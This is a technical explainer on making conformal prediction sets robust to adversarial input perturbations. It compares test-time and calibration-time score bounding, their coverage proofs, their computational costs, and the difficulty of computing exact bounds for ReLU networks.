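# Robust conformal prediction by bounding scores over a perturbation ball, and what the bounds cost to compute

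## Conformal prediction and the perturbations that break its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the right answer with a probability the user picks in advance. An ordinary photo classifier returns one label and a list of probabilities, with no guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. With conformal prediction at a 90% setting, the same classifier might return {cat} for one photo, {cat, dog} for another and five labels for a blurry third, and on average at least nine sets in ten contain the true label. This guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but it relies on one assumption about the data, which someone who can slightly alter the inputs can violate. Robust conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee, most often by replacing either the test scores or the calibration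 scores with guaranteed bounds on their minimum or maximum over all the alterations the attacker could make.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), is split conformal prediction. It goes like this:

1. Train a model f on one part of the labelled data. For a classifier, f(x)_y is the probability that the model assigns to label y on input x.
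2. Pick a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly label y fits input x. High means a poor fit. The simplest choice is s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y.
3. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute sᵢ = s(xᵢ, yᵢ) for each, using the true labels.
4. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest. The score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the threshold q, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
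5. For a new input xₙ₊₁, compute s(xₙ₊₁, y) for every possible label y and return C(xₙ₊₁) = {y : s(xₙ₊₁, y) ≤ q}.

With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈501 × 0.9⌉ = 451. If the 451st smallest score is 0.85, a label enters the set whenever its predicted probability is at least 0.15. If the rank exceeds n, no such score exists, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set is trivial, meaning it contains every label. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

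### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes only that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, therefore call independence sufficient but stronger than necessary.

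The proof starts from the score function, which depends only on the training data and is therefore fixed during calibration and testing. Applying a fixed function to exchangeable points gives exchangeable scores, so the n calibration scores and the score of the new input with its true label, sₙ₊₁, are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the rank of sₙ₊₁ among these n+1 scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n+1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, which means that sₙ₊₁ has rank at most b = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The probability of this, called the coverage, is b/(n+1), as Marques shows in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023). Because b was rounded up, the coverage is at least 1 − α. For 500 calibration examples it is 451/501, or 90.02%. Coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n+1), unless ties between scores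 push it higher.

This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but a poor model produces larger prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

The guarantee is marginal, which means that the probability is averaged over random draws of the calibration set and the test point. A method could reach 90% by always covering nine of ten equally common kinds of image and never covering the tenth. The guarantee also may not hold for a particular calibration set, since an unlucky draw gives a threshold that is too low, and that threshold is used for every later input. Most users would like conditional coverage, which is coverage of at least 1 − α for each input x, but no method can guarantee that from finite data without strong further assumptions.

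### Three scores

The score 1 − f(x)_y often goes by the name HPS. It tends to give the smallest sets on average, at the price of covering easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, designed a different score, usually called APS for adaptive prediction sets, to come closer to conditional coverage. It adds up the probabilities of all labels that the model ranks above y, then adds a random share of the probability of y itself:

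s(x, y) = Σ f(x)_y′ over all y′ with f(x)_y′ > f(x)_y, plus u · f(x)_y, with u drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

If a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second label has an HPS score of 0.7 and an APS score between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the random u. Simpler versions of APS fix u at 1, which here gives 0.9. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) note in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that randomized scores keep the coverage guarantee as long as the calibration and test scores remain independent draws from the same distribution.

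For regression, where y is a number, the usual choice is the score from conformalized quantile regression (CQR). One trains the model to output two quantiles of y given x, a low one t_lo(x) at level α/2 and a high one t_hi(x) at level 1 − α/2, and sets

s(x, y) = max{t_lo(x) − y, y − t_hi(x)}.

The score is negative when y is between the two quantiles and positive when it is outside them. If the quantiles are 10 and 20, then y = 23 has a score of 3 and y = 12 has a score of −2. The prediction set is the interval from t_lo(x) − q to t_hi(x) + q, so calibration widens the raw interval when the model's quantiles are too close together and narrows it when they are too far apart.

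Some papers use conformity scores, where a high score means a good fit, instead of nonconformity scores. The two differ by a sign, so switching between them reverses every inequality and swaps minima with maxima.

### The attacker and the perturbation ball

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network gets it wrong. To prove anything about such inputs one has to say how much change counts as slight. The standard device is the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original:

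B_ε(x) = {x̃ : ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, measure the distance in three ways. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. These differ a great deal in high dimensions, so a radius has to be stated together with its norm. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing every one of them by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.55 and an ℓ1 distance of about 31.

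The relevant threat model here is evasion, in which the calibration set is clean and the attacker changes only the test input, moving it from x to some x̃ in the ball while the true label stays the same. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) also studies poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the calibration data to move the threshold. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), a later paper on robustness certificates that take little compute, assumes that an evasion attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the clean input, but not the random noise that the defender draws afresh for each query. It also states that exchangeability must hold for the hidden clean input, not the altered one that the defender receives.

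The defender sees x̃ and has to reason about x. Distance is symmetric under any of the three norms, so if x̃ lies within ε of x, then x lies within ε of x̃. Other kinds of perturbation lack this symmetry. For binary data, such as the features of nodes in a graph, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a ball with two budgets, in which the attacker may turn at most r_a zeros into ones and at most r_d ones into zeros. If r_a = 2 and r_d = 0, the attacker can change the clean input 1000 to 1110. The same ball drawn around 1110 contains only 1110 and 1111, so it leaves out the clean input.

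The defender needs the inverse ball B⁻¹(x̃), the smallest set around x̃ that contains every clean input from which the attacker could have reached x̃. For binary data, this means swapping the attacker's budgets for adding and deleting ones. If the attacker can add up to two ones and delete none, the inverse ball around 1110 contains every input reached by deleting up to two ones, including 1000. Similarly, if the attacker inserts words into a text, the inverse ball contains the texts reached by deleting words. Methods that compute bounds around the test input need the inverse ball, while methods that compute bounds around clean calibration points need the original ball because they start from the clean input x, as the attacker does.

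### What an attack does to coverage

The proof of coverage used the fact that the test score is equally likely to take any rank among the n+1 scores. This fails under attack because the attacker searches the ball for a point where s(x̃, yₙ₊₁) is large, while the calibration inputs are left unchanged. Swapping the test score with a calibration score then changes the joint distribution. In the example with 500 calibration points, a clean test score lands above the threshold with probability 50/501. Under attack, any test score that the attacker can raise past q also lands above it. Against a perfect attacker, coverage falls to the probability that the maximum of s(x′, yₙ₊₁) over all x′ in B_ε(xₙ₊₁) is at most q. The calibration data put no lower bound on that probability.

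In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured the loss of coverage on three image collections: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used residual networks that others had trained on clean images for CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and trained their own for CIFAR100. They randomly split the held-out images into calibration and test halves, and repeated the split 50 times. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the model's loss and moves the image back into the ball if a step takes it outside. The target coverage was 90%, the score was 1 − f(x)_y, and perturbation size was measured in ℓ2 distance.

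| Dataset | Radius ε | Coverage, clean | Coverage, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.125 | about 90% | 27.27% | 89.94% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.125 | about 90% | 29.24% | 71.03% | 12.19% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | about 90% | 38.02% | 75.69% | 19.59% |

These radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by about 0.002, roughly half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Papers on adversarial defences commonly use a budget of 0.5 on the same images. The coverage measured under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case coverage, since a better attack at the same radius could push it lower.

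On CIFAR10 the attacked coverage nearly equals the attacked accuracy, probably because the classifier gets almost exactly 90% of clean images right, so one label per set is nearly enough to reach the target. The harder datasets need larger sets, and the extra labels cover some images that the classifier gets wrong. But a prediction set can also do worse than the classifier. When Gendler and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR10 with another architecture, VGG-19, coverage fell to about 30%, although the network still classified 54.96% of the attacked images correctly. This is probably because the network gets 93.1% of clean images right, more than the target, so calibration sets a strict threshold and even the top label is excluded when its probability drops.

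On attacked CIFAR10 images, coverage with the HPS score also varied widely across classes and tended to fall below the target for birds, cats, deer and dogs. Coverage with APS varied much less.

Gendler and colleagues tried treating the attack as a distribution shift and correcting for its estimated size. They used a method by Cauchois and colleagues, which raises the threshold according to an estimate of how far the test scores have drifted from the calibration scores. On attacked CIFAR10 images, coverage fell below the 90% target with the network trained on clean images and with two others trained on lightly noised ones. It reached the target only with a network trained on noisier images. This is unsurprising, because the calibration data contain no attacked images and so give no information about how strong the attack will be. The size of the perturbation therefore has to be assumed, by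 setting ε.

### Robust coverage

Once one has fixed ε and the norm, the goal is a set C_ε such that

P[yₙ₊₁ ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ in B_ε(xₙ₊₁)] ≥ 1 − α.

This is robust coverage, and its strength depends on where "for every" appears. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski put it inside the probability, as here. Jeary and colleagues put it outside, requiring that for every perturbation of size at most ε, the probability of coverage is at least 1 − α. This is a weaker requirement if it refers to a single fixed perturbation added to all inputs. Each perturbation might then break coverage on a different fraction α of the inputs, so an attacker who chooses a new perturbation for each image, as real attackers do, could break coverage on far more than α of them. With "for every" inside, the prediction set must contain the true label at every point in the ball at once, so the guarantee does not depend on the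 attack algorithm.

The probability is still marginal, now over the calibration set and the hidden clean input, so robust coverage is not guaranteed for any single image or class. The guarantee also requires the perturbation to stay within ε. Gendler and colleagues warn that their method, which averages scores over random noise, may lose its coverage if the attacker exceeds the assumed radius or if the clean data were not exchangeable.

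Robust coverage alone is easy to achieve. A method that returns every label for every input satisfies the definition at any radius and any α, but it is useless. The difficulty is keeping the sets small, so competing methods differ mainly in their average set size at a given ε and α, and secondarily in the computation they need to achieve it.

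## Replacing each score by its minimum or maximum over the ball

An attack removes the true label from the prediction set by pushing its score above the threshold. The defender can counter this by lowering the test scores or by raising the threshold, and the perturbation ball determines by how much. For an input x and a label y, define

s_min(x, y) = the minimum of s(x′, y) over all x′ in B⁻¹(x),

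s_max(x, y) = the maximum of s(x′, y) over all x′ in B_ε(x).

Under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the two balls are the same. Test-time bounding compares the minimum score over the ball around the received input with the ordinary threshold. Calibration-time bounding replaces each calibration score with its maximum over the ball, which raises the threshold, and leaves the test scores unchanged. Both methods assume a clean calibration set.

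### Test-time bounding

1. Calibrate on clean data as usual, so that q is the calibration score of rank b = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
2. For the received input x̃ and every label y, compute a lower bound L(x̃, y) ≤ s_min(x̃, y).
3. Return {y : L(x̃, y) ≤ q}.

To prove that this works, let x be the clean input from which the attacker reached x̃. Then x lies in B⁻¹(x̃), so it is one of the points over which the minimum runs, and for every label y

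L(x̃, y) ≤ s_min(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y).

The true label therefore enters the set whenever s(x, y) ≤ q. This inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α, because x is clean and exchangeable with the calibration inputs. The argument does not depend on the attacker's choice of x̃, so it holds for every point of the ball at once, as robust coverage requires.

Since the inequality holds for every label, the robust set for x̃ contains the plain set for x, even though the defender never sees x. With exact bounds, the robust set is the union of the plain sets of all inputs in B⁻¹(x̃), which are the inputs that could be the clean x.

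With randomized scores such as APS, the plain set of the clean input contains the true label only with some probability. The proof still works for a fixed random draw u, because the minimum over the ball cannot exceed the clean score computed with the same u. The requirement in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) is that the true label be at least as likely to enter the robust set of the attacked input as the plain set of the clean one.

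In regression, y can take infinitely many values, so one cannot check them one at a time. For the CQR score, Jeary and colleagues bound the two predicted quantiles over the ball and return the interval from the lowest possible t_lo minus q to the highest possible t_hi plus q. Suppose q = 1 and the quantiles at x̃ are 10 and 20, but within the ball the lower one can fall to 9 and the upper one can rise to 22. The plain interval is then 9 to 21, and the robust interval is 8 to 23. The widening depends on the input and can differ between the two ends.

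### Calibration-time bounding

1. For each calibration example, compute an upper bound Uᵢ ≥ s_max(xᵢ, yᵢ), using the true label.
2. Let Q be the value of rank b among U₁, …, Uₙ.
3. For the received input x̃, return {y : s(x̃, y) ≤ Q}.

The proof uses the fact that s_max is a fixed function of an input and its label, just as s is. Applying it to n+1 exchangeable points gives n+1 exchangeable maxima. The defender cannot compute the last one, s_max(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁), which depends on the clean input and the true label, but the proof only needs it to exist. Let q_max be the value of rank b among the n exact calibration maxima. By the same rank argument as for ordinary scores, s_max(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁) ≤ q_max with probability at least 1 − α, and when this happens

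s(x̃, yₙ₊₁) ≤ s_max(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁) ≤ q_max ≤ Q.

The left inequality holds because x̃ lies in the ball around xₙ₊₁. The right inequality holds because raising numbers in a list cannot lower the value at a given rank.

The attack breaks exchangeability because it changes only the test point. Calibration-time bounding restores exchangeability by treating every calibration point as if the attacker had moved it to its worst position too. Jeary and colleagues use this idea to prove their version valid. They treat the worst-case points as draws from a separate distribution and run ordinary conformal prediction on that distribution.

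For CQR, the calibration maximum is the larger of two numbers: the highest possible t_lo minus y, and y minus the lowest possible t_hi. A larger threshold widens every test interval by the same amount at both ends, regardless of how sensitive the model is at that input.

### A worked example

In this example, a classifier has a separate sigmoid output for each class, so the probabilities need not sum to 1, and the score is s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, the threshold has rank ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8.

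| Calibration example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Maximum over the ball | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The ordinary threshold is 0.45, and the threshold from the maxima is 0.62. A test input arrives, possibly altered, with four candidate labels.

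| Label | Score | Minimum over the ball | Plain: score ≤ 0.45 | Test-time: minimum ≤ 0.45 | Calibration-time: score ≤ 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.18 | in | in | in |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | out | in | in |
| C | 0.90 | 0.78 | out | out | out |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | out | out | in |

Ordinary conformal prediction returns {A}, test-time bounding {A, B} and calibration-time bounding {A, B, D}. Label B's score at the clean input may have been as low as 0.40, which would have put it in the ordinary prediction set, and a small perturbation could then have raised it to 0.55. Label D's score was at least 0.50 at every possible clean input, so if D is the true label, ordinary conformal prediction would have missed it even without an attack, and test-time bounding is allowed to miss it too. Calibration-time bounding includes D because it compares D's score of 0.60 with a threshold that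 allows for attacks on the calibration examples, without checking how far D's score could have moved.

The test-time set can also contain a label that the calibration-time set leaves out, such as a fifth label with a score of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.42. Neither robust set has to contain the other, but Jeary and colleagues prove that both always contain the plain set for the same received input. In their image experiments, test-time bounding gave slightly smaller sets.

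We can also use the calibration maxima to estimate how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction would keep under attack. In the example, six of the nine maxima are at or below the ordinary threshold of 0.45, so the worst-case coverage is about 6/10, or 60%, instead of 80%. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) use this calculation to put a lower bound on the coverage of undefended prediction sets. With only nine calibration examples, the estimate depends heavily on which ones were drawn.

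### What loose bounds cost

Both proofs of coverage hold with any sound bound in place of the exact minimum or maximum, which is infeasible to compute for large networks. Test-time bounding needs L to be at or below the minimum, and calibration-time bounding needs each Uᵢ to be at or above the maximum. The bounds can come from different algorithms, so one could use more computation on some inputs than on others, or keep the tighter of two sound bounds.

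Looser bounds make the prediction sets larger. If every lower bound is at most g below the true minimum, the test-time set is no larger than the one exact bounds would give with a threshold of q + g. If every upper bound is at most g above the true maximum, Q is at most q_max + g. For any score between 0 and 1, 0 is a sound lower bound and 1 is a sound upper bound, but using either produces trivial sets.

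In test-time bounding, a useless bound can add only its own label, and only at that one input. In calibration-time bounding, the effect depends on how many bounds are useless. Suppose the algorithm fails on calibration example 1 above and returns 1.00 instead of 0.10. The value of rank 8 rises from 0.62 to 0.85, and the set stays {A, B, D}. If the algorithm also fails on example 2, the value of rank 8 becomes 1.00 and every future set is trivial. In general, the threshold becomes useless once more than n − b bounds fail. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, n − b is 49, so an algorithm that fails on one image in ten makes every prediction set trivial. A loose bound does not change the threshold if the example's true maximum already lies above it, as in example 9.

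The coverage proof requires a bound that is no lower than the true maximum score over the ball. An attack on a calibration image can miss the worst point, so the highest score it finds may be below that maximum. Prediction sets calibrated on such scores may still reach the target coverage in tests against the same attack, but the proof no longer applies to them.

### Which version covers more than it has to

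With exact bounds, calibration-time bounding gives coverage at most slightly above 1 − α under the strongest possible attack. That attack picks the point in the ball where the true label's score is highest, so the test score equals s_max(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁). The set contains the true label exactly when this maximum has rank at most b among the n+1 maxima. Without ties, this happens with probability b/(n+1), as with ordinary scores on clean data. Since b is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Coverage can be higher against weaker attacks or on clean inputs.

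The strongest attack on test-time bounding is different. Here the attacker wants a point x̃ whose own ball contains no low score for the true label, so the relevant quantity is

t = the maximum of s_min(x̃, yₙ₊₁) over all x̃ in B_ε(xₙ₊₁).

Every one of these minima is at most the clean score s = s(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁), so t ≤ s. Splitting the event t ≤ q according to whether the clean score also passes the threshold gives

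P[t ≤ q] = P[s ≤ q] + P[t ≤ q < s] = b/(n+1) + P[t ≤ q < s].

The last term is the wasted coverage, the probability that ordinary conformal prediction would have missed the true label on the clean input but test-time bounding includes it however the attacker perturbs the input.

A one-dimensional example shows when this happens. Let ε = 1 and the threshold q = 0.45. Suppose the score of the true label peaks at 0.6 at the clean input x and falls by 0.2 per unit of distance on both sides. Wherever the attacker puts x̃, the interval of radius 1 around it reaches a point at least one unit from x, where the score is at most 0.4. The label therefore always enters the prediction set, even though its clean score is above the threshold. Suppose instead that the score rises from left to right by 0.2 per unit and is again 0.6 at x. If the attacker submits x + 1, the lowest score in the interval from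 x to x + 2 is 0.6, so the label is excluded. The unnecessary coverage therefore comes from clean inputs at narrow peaks of the score, where the model does badly but would do better on almost any nearby input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues noted in 2024 that their robust guarantee gives only a lower limit on coverage, while ordinary conformal prediction also gives an upper one. They left the upper limit to future work, but considered taking the lowest value of s_min(x̃, yₙ₊₁) over all x̃ in the ball around the clean test input, which the defender does not have. For calibration-time bounding with exact bounds, the rank argument gives an upper limit without needing the clean input.

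A method that wastes less coverage can still return larger sets, as calibration-time bounding did in the worked example. Its single threshold has to be high enough to protect the sensitive inputs, so it admits extra labels on inputs where an attack could barely change the scores. Test-time bounding allows each score only the change possible at that input, which can remove more labels than its extra coverage adds.

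### Computation and changes of radius

Test-time bounding computes a bound for every label of every test input. Calibration-time bounding computes one for the true label of each calibration example, and prediction then uses only ordinary scores. With 1,000 classes and 5,000 calibration examples, calibration-time bounding computes 5,000 bounds in total, while test-time bounding computes that many for the first five test inputs.

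Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both versions on CIFAR10 with 204 calibration images, 100 test images and scores averaged over 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

| | Calibration | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time bounding | 0.15 s | 2.93 s | 3.08 s |
| Calibration-time bounding | 0.79 s | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |

The difference comes almost entirely from the number of bounds, 1,000 in one case and 204 in the other, at about three milliseconds each. These times probably leave out running the network, since running it on ten thousand copies of 204 images in 0.15 seconds would require more than 13 million runs per second. If so, the saving on the whole pipeline is smaller than the factor of three in the table, because both versions need those runs in their setting.

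The saving matters more when computing the bound is the slow step. One of the verifiers that Jeary and colleagues used took about 7.2 seconds per image on their CIFAR100 network. Bounding the scores of their 4,500 calibration images therefore takes about nine hours, but only has to be done once. Bounding at test time avoids this initial computation but makes users wait about seven seconds longer for each prediction.

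Test-time bounding is more flexible if ε may change later, because its threshold comes from clean scores and does not depend on ε. Jeary and colleagues therefore recommend it where the radius may vary between test inputs. The proof allows this because it only requires that the ball used for each input contain the clean version of that input. One could even use a different norm for some inputs.

Calibration-time bounding requires recomputing all n upper bounds when the radius changes. Thresholds for several radii can be computed and stored in advance, but the guarantee still assumes the same radius for all inputs. If the radius varies with the input, coverage can fail on different inputs at different radii, and the total failure probability can exceed α.

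### When the two versions coincide

Suppose that no score can change by more than a constant c between two inputs within distance ε of each other. This is the case, for example, if the score has Lipschitz constant K, with c = Kε. Then s(x̃, y) − c is a sound lower bound at test time and s(xᵢ, yᵢ) + c a sound upper bound at calibration time. Test-time bounding includes y when

s(x̃, y) − c ≤ q.

In calibration-time bounding, adding c to every calibration score raises the threshold from q to q + c, so it includes y when

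s(x̃, y) ≤ q + c.

These conditions are the same, so the two versions return identical sets. They also take the same amount of computation, because neither computes anything for individual inputs beyond the ordinary score.

Gendler and colleagues use a method of this form. They average the score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and transform the result so that it changes by at most ε/σ over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The defender then only has to add ε/σ to the threshold.

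A constant bound has to cover the largest change in any score, so it loses the advantage of bounding each input separately. In the worked example, the largest change is 0.17, for calibration example 8. If 0.17 were the limit for all inputs and labels, both versions would use a threshold of 0.62 and return {A, B, D}, whereas exact test-time bounds gave {A, B}.

### Bounding both sides at once

In their 2025 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues summarize calibration-time bounding with a formula that differs from the rule above. Converted to nonconformity scores, it replaces the calibration scores with upper bounds and the test scores with lower bounds, giving {y : L(x̃, y) ≤ Q}. They attribute the formula to the 2024 paper, but the proposition there uses the test score itself rather than a bound on it, as does the theorem of Jeary and colleagues. The formula is probably a mistake, but it does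 not affect the method the 2025 paper proposes, which does not bound individual scores.

The formula is still valid, because lowering the test scores can only add labels, but it uses both kinds of bound and so gives larger sets than necessary. For example, if each bound shifts the score by a constant c, the effective threshold becomes q + 2c instead of q + c.

In fact, it protects against attacks of twice the stated size. Suppose the attacker moves x by up to 2ε in one of the three norms, and let z be the midpoint between x and x̃. Then z lies within ε of both, so its score for the true label is at most s_max(x, y) and at least s_min(x̃, y). Therefore L(x̃, y) ≤ s_max(x, y), and the rest of the calibration-time proof still holds. The only extra condition is that the midpoint of two valid inputs is also valid, which is true of images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

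By the same argument, a defender can choose to split a radius between calibration and test time. If they use upper bounds over radius ε₁ at calibration and lower bounds over radius ε₂ at test time, they get robust coverage at radius ε₁ + ε₂. Someone who has already calibrated for one radius could therefore cover a larger one without recalibrating.

### Where the rule came from

Calibrating on the worst case over a ball goes back at least to Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They consider a family of prediction sets that grow with a parameter λ, and a loss that never increases as the set grows. For each λ, they estimate the expected loss on the calibration data and add a margin for sampling error. They then take the smallest λ at and above which this total stays below α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the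 calibration set, the expected loss on new inputs is at most α.

Near the end, the paper replaces the loss with its largest value over an ℓ∞ ball around each input. It describes the resulting procedure as statistically valid but adds that carrying it out "would require computational innovations".

This already contains calibration-time bounding in a slightly different form. Let the sets be {y : s(x, y) ≤ λ}, and let the loss be 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The worst-case loss on an example is then 1 exactly when s_max(xᵢ, yᵢ) > λ, so the average worst-case loss is the share of calibration maxima above λ. The margin raises the threshold. With 500 examples and α = δ = 0.1, the simplest margin in the paper is about 0.048, so at most 26 maxima may lie above λ, compared with 49 under the rank rule. Bates and colleagues recommend sharper margins that allow more. The sets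 are larger than under the rank rule, but they protect the user against an unlucky calibration draw, which the marginal guarantee does not.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, dropped δ and asked only that the expected loss, averaged over calibration draws too, be at most α. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i and B is the largest possible loss, their rule is

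λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

For adversarial inputs they again replace each Lᵢ(λ) with its supremum over the allowed perturbations. The new losses still fall as λ grows and remain exchangeable, so the original theorem applies to them. With the miscoverage loss, the condition becomes

(number of maxima above λ) + 1 ≤ α(n+1),

which is the same as asking that at least (n+1)(1−α) of the maxima lie at or below λ. The smallest such λ is the maximum of rank b, exactly the threshold of calibration-time bounding. In the worked example, α(n+1) = 2, so one maximum may lie above the threshold, and λ̂ = 0.62.

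Worst-case risk control is more general than robust coverage because it works for any bounded loss that falls as the set grows. When a model marks the pixels of a tumour in a scan, for example, the loss can be the share of tumour pixels that the set leaves out, so that missing half of them counts much more than missing one. Worst-case risk control then limits the expected share that an attacker could make the set miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested ordinary risk control on medical images and three other tasks, but reported no experiments on the worst-case version.

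Between these two papers, Gendler and colleagues gave a computable bound for the special case of a constant shift. In 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues proved the general form of test-time bounding, which works with any bound on the score over any kind of perturbation ball. They called this a slight generalization of Gendler and colleagues' result, since it bounds each score directly instead of moving the threshold by a fixed amount. They also gave the calibration-time rule. Jeary and colleagues published the same two rules that year, with bounds from neural network verifiers, and described Zargarbashi and colleagues' paper as contemporaneous work whose text and code they had not been able to see.

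All of these proofs take the bounds as given. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that *Conformal Risk Control* contains no algorithm for the worst-case loss, and in their 2026 paper they describe evaluating that loss as a certification problem in its own right. For a neural network, this evaluation means proving a statement about the output at all of the infinitely many points in the ball.

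## Why the exact minimum or maximum is hard to compute for a neural network

If the score were a linear function w·x + b, its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x would be w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁, because the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁. The exact minimum or maximum is harder to compute for a neural network because the nonlinear step after each layer divides the ball into pieces with a different linear function on each, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

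### Pieces and cases

Most results on exact bounds concern networks that use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU to the result z. It outputs z if z is positive (the neuron is on) and 0 if z is negative (the neuron is off).

If we fix which neurons are on, those neurons copy their sums and the rest output zero, so the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that produce this on/off pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a region with flat sides. The network is called piecewise linear because it is linear on each such region. Minimizing a linear function over the part of a region inside an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For an ℓ2 ball, the problem is convex and still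 easy. The exact minimum over the ball is the smallest of the minima over all the regions.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts neurons into those that are on for every input in the ball, those that are off for every input in the ball, and those that can be either. Only neurons in the last group add to the number of on/off patterns to consider, and each one doubles it. Thirty such neurons allow about a billion patterns, and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰.

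Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) on the interval [−1, 1], which is the ball of radius 1 around 0. The first neuron receives x + 1, which is never negative here, so it always passes its input along. The second receives x, which can have either sign. This leaves two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, the second neuron is off and f(x) = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1.
- If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1.

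The exact range is therefore [0, 1], with the minimum at x = −1. On the smaller ball from 0.2 to 0.8, both neurons are on and f equals 1 throughout, so neither neuron has to be split into cases.

Larger radii usually leave more neurons undecided, and the running time can rise steeply. A verifier is an algorithm that bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs, and it is complete if it can reach the exact bounds given enough time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested an early complete verifier on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 neurons. For one input, proving that no attack existed took 6 seconds at the smallest of five radii and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest.

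### Searching through the cases

One can hand all the cases to a general-purpose solver by writing them as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose an undecided neuron has input z between l < 0 and u > 0. Call its output a and add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. The example network needs one such variable, for its second neuron. The program then minimizes or maximizes x + 1 − a subject to a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ δ and a ≤ x + 1 − δ.

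Solvers for these programs, and most specialized verifiers, use branch and bound. To find the minimum of an output over a ball, it goes like this:

1. Evaluate the network at some points of the ball, perhaps chosen by an attack. The lowest value found so far is an upper limit on the minimum.
2. Compute a cheap lower bound for the region under consideration. A mixed-integer solver gets one by letting each δ take fractional values.
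3. If this bound is no lower than the best value found, discard the region, since it can't contain anything better.
4. Otherwise pick an undecided neuron and split the region into the part where it is on and the part where it is off. Repeat the procedure on both parts.

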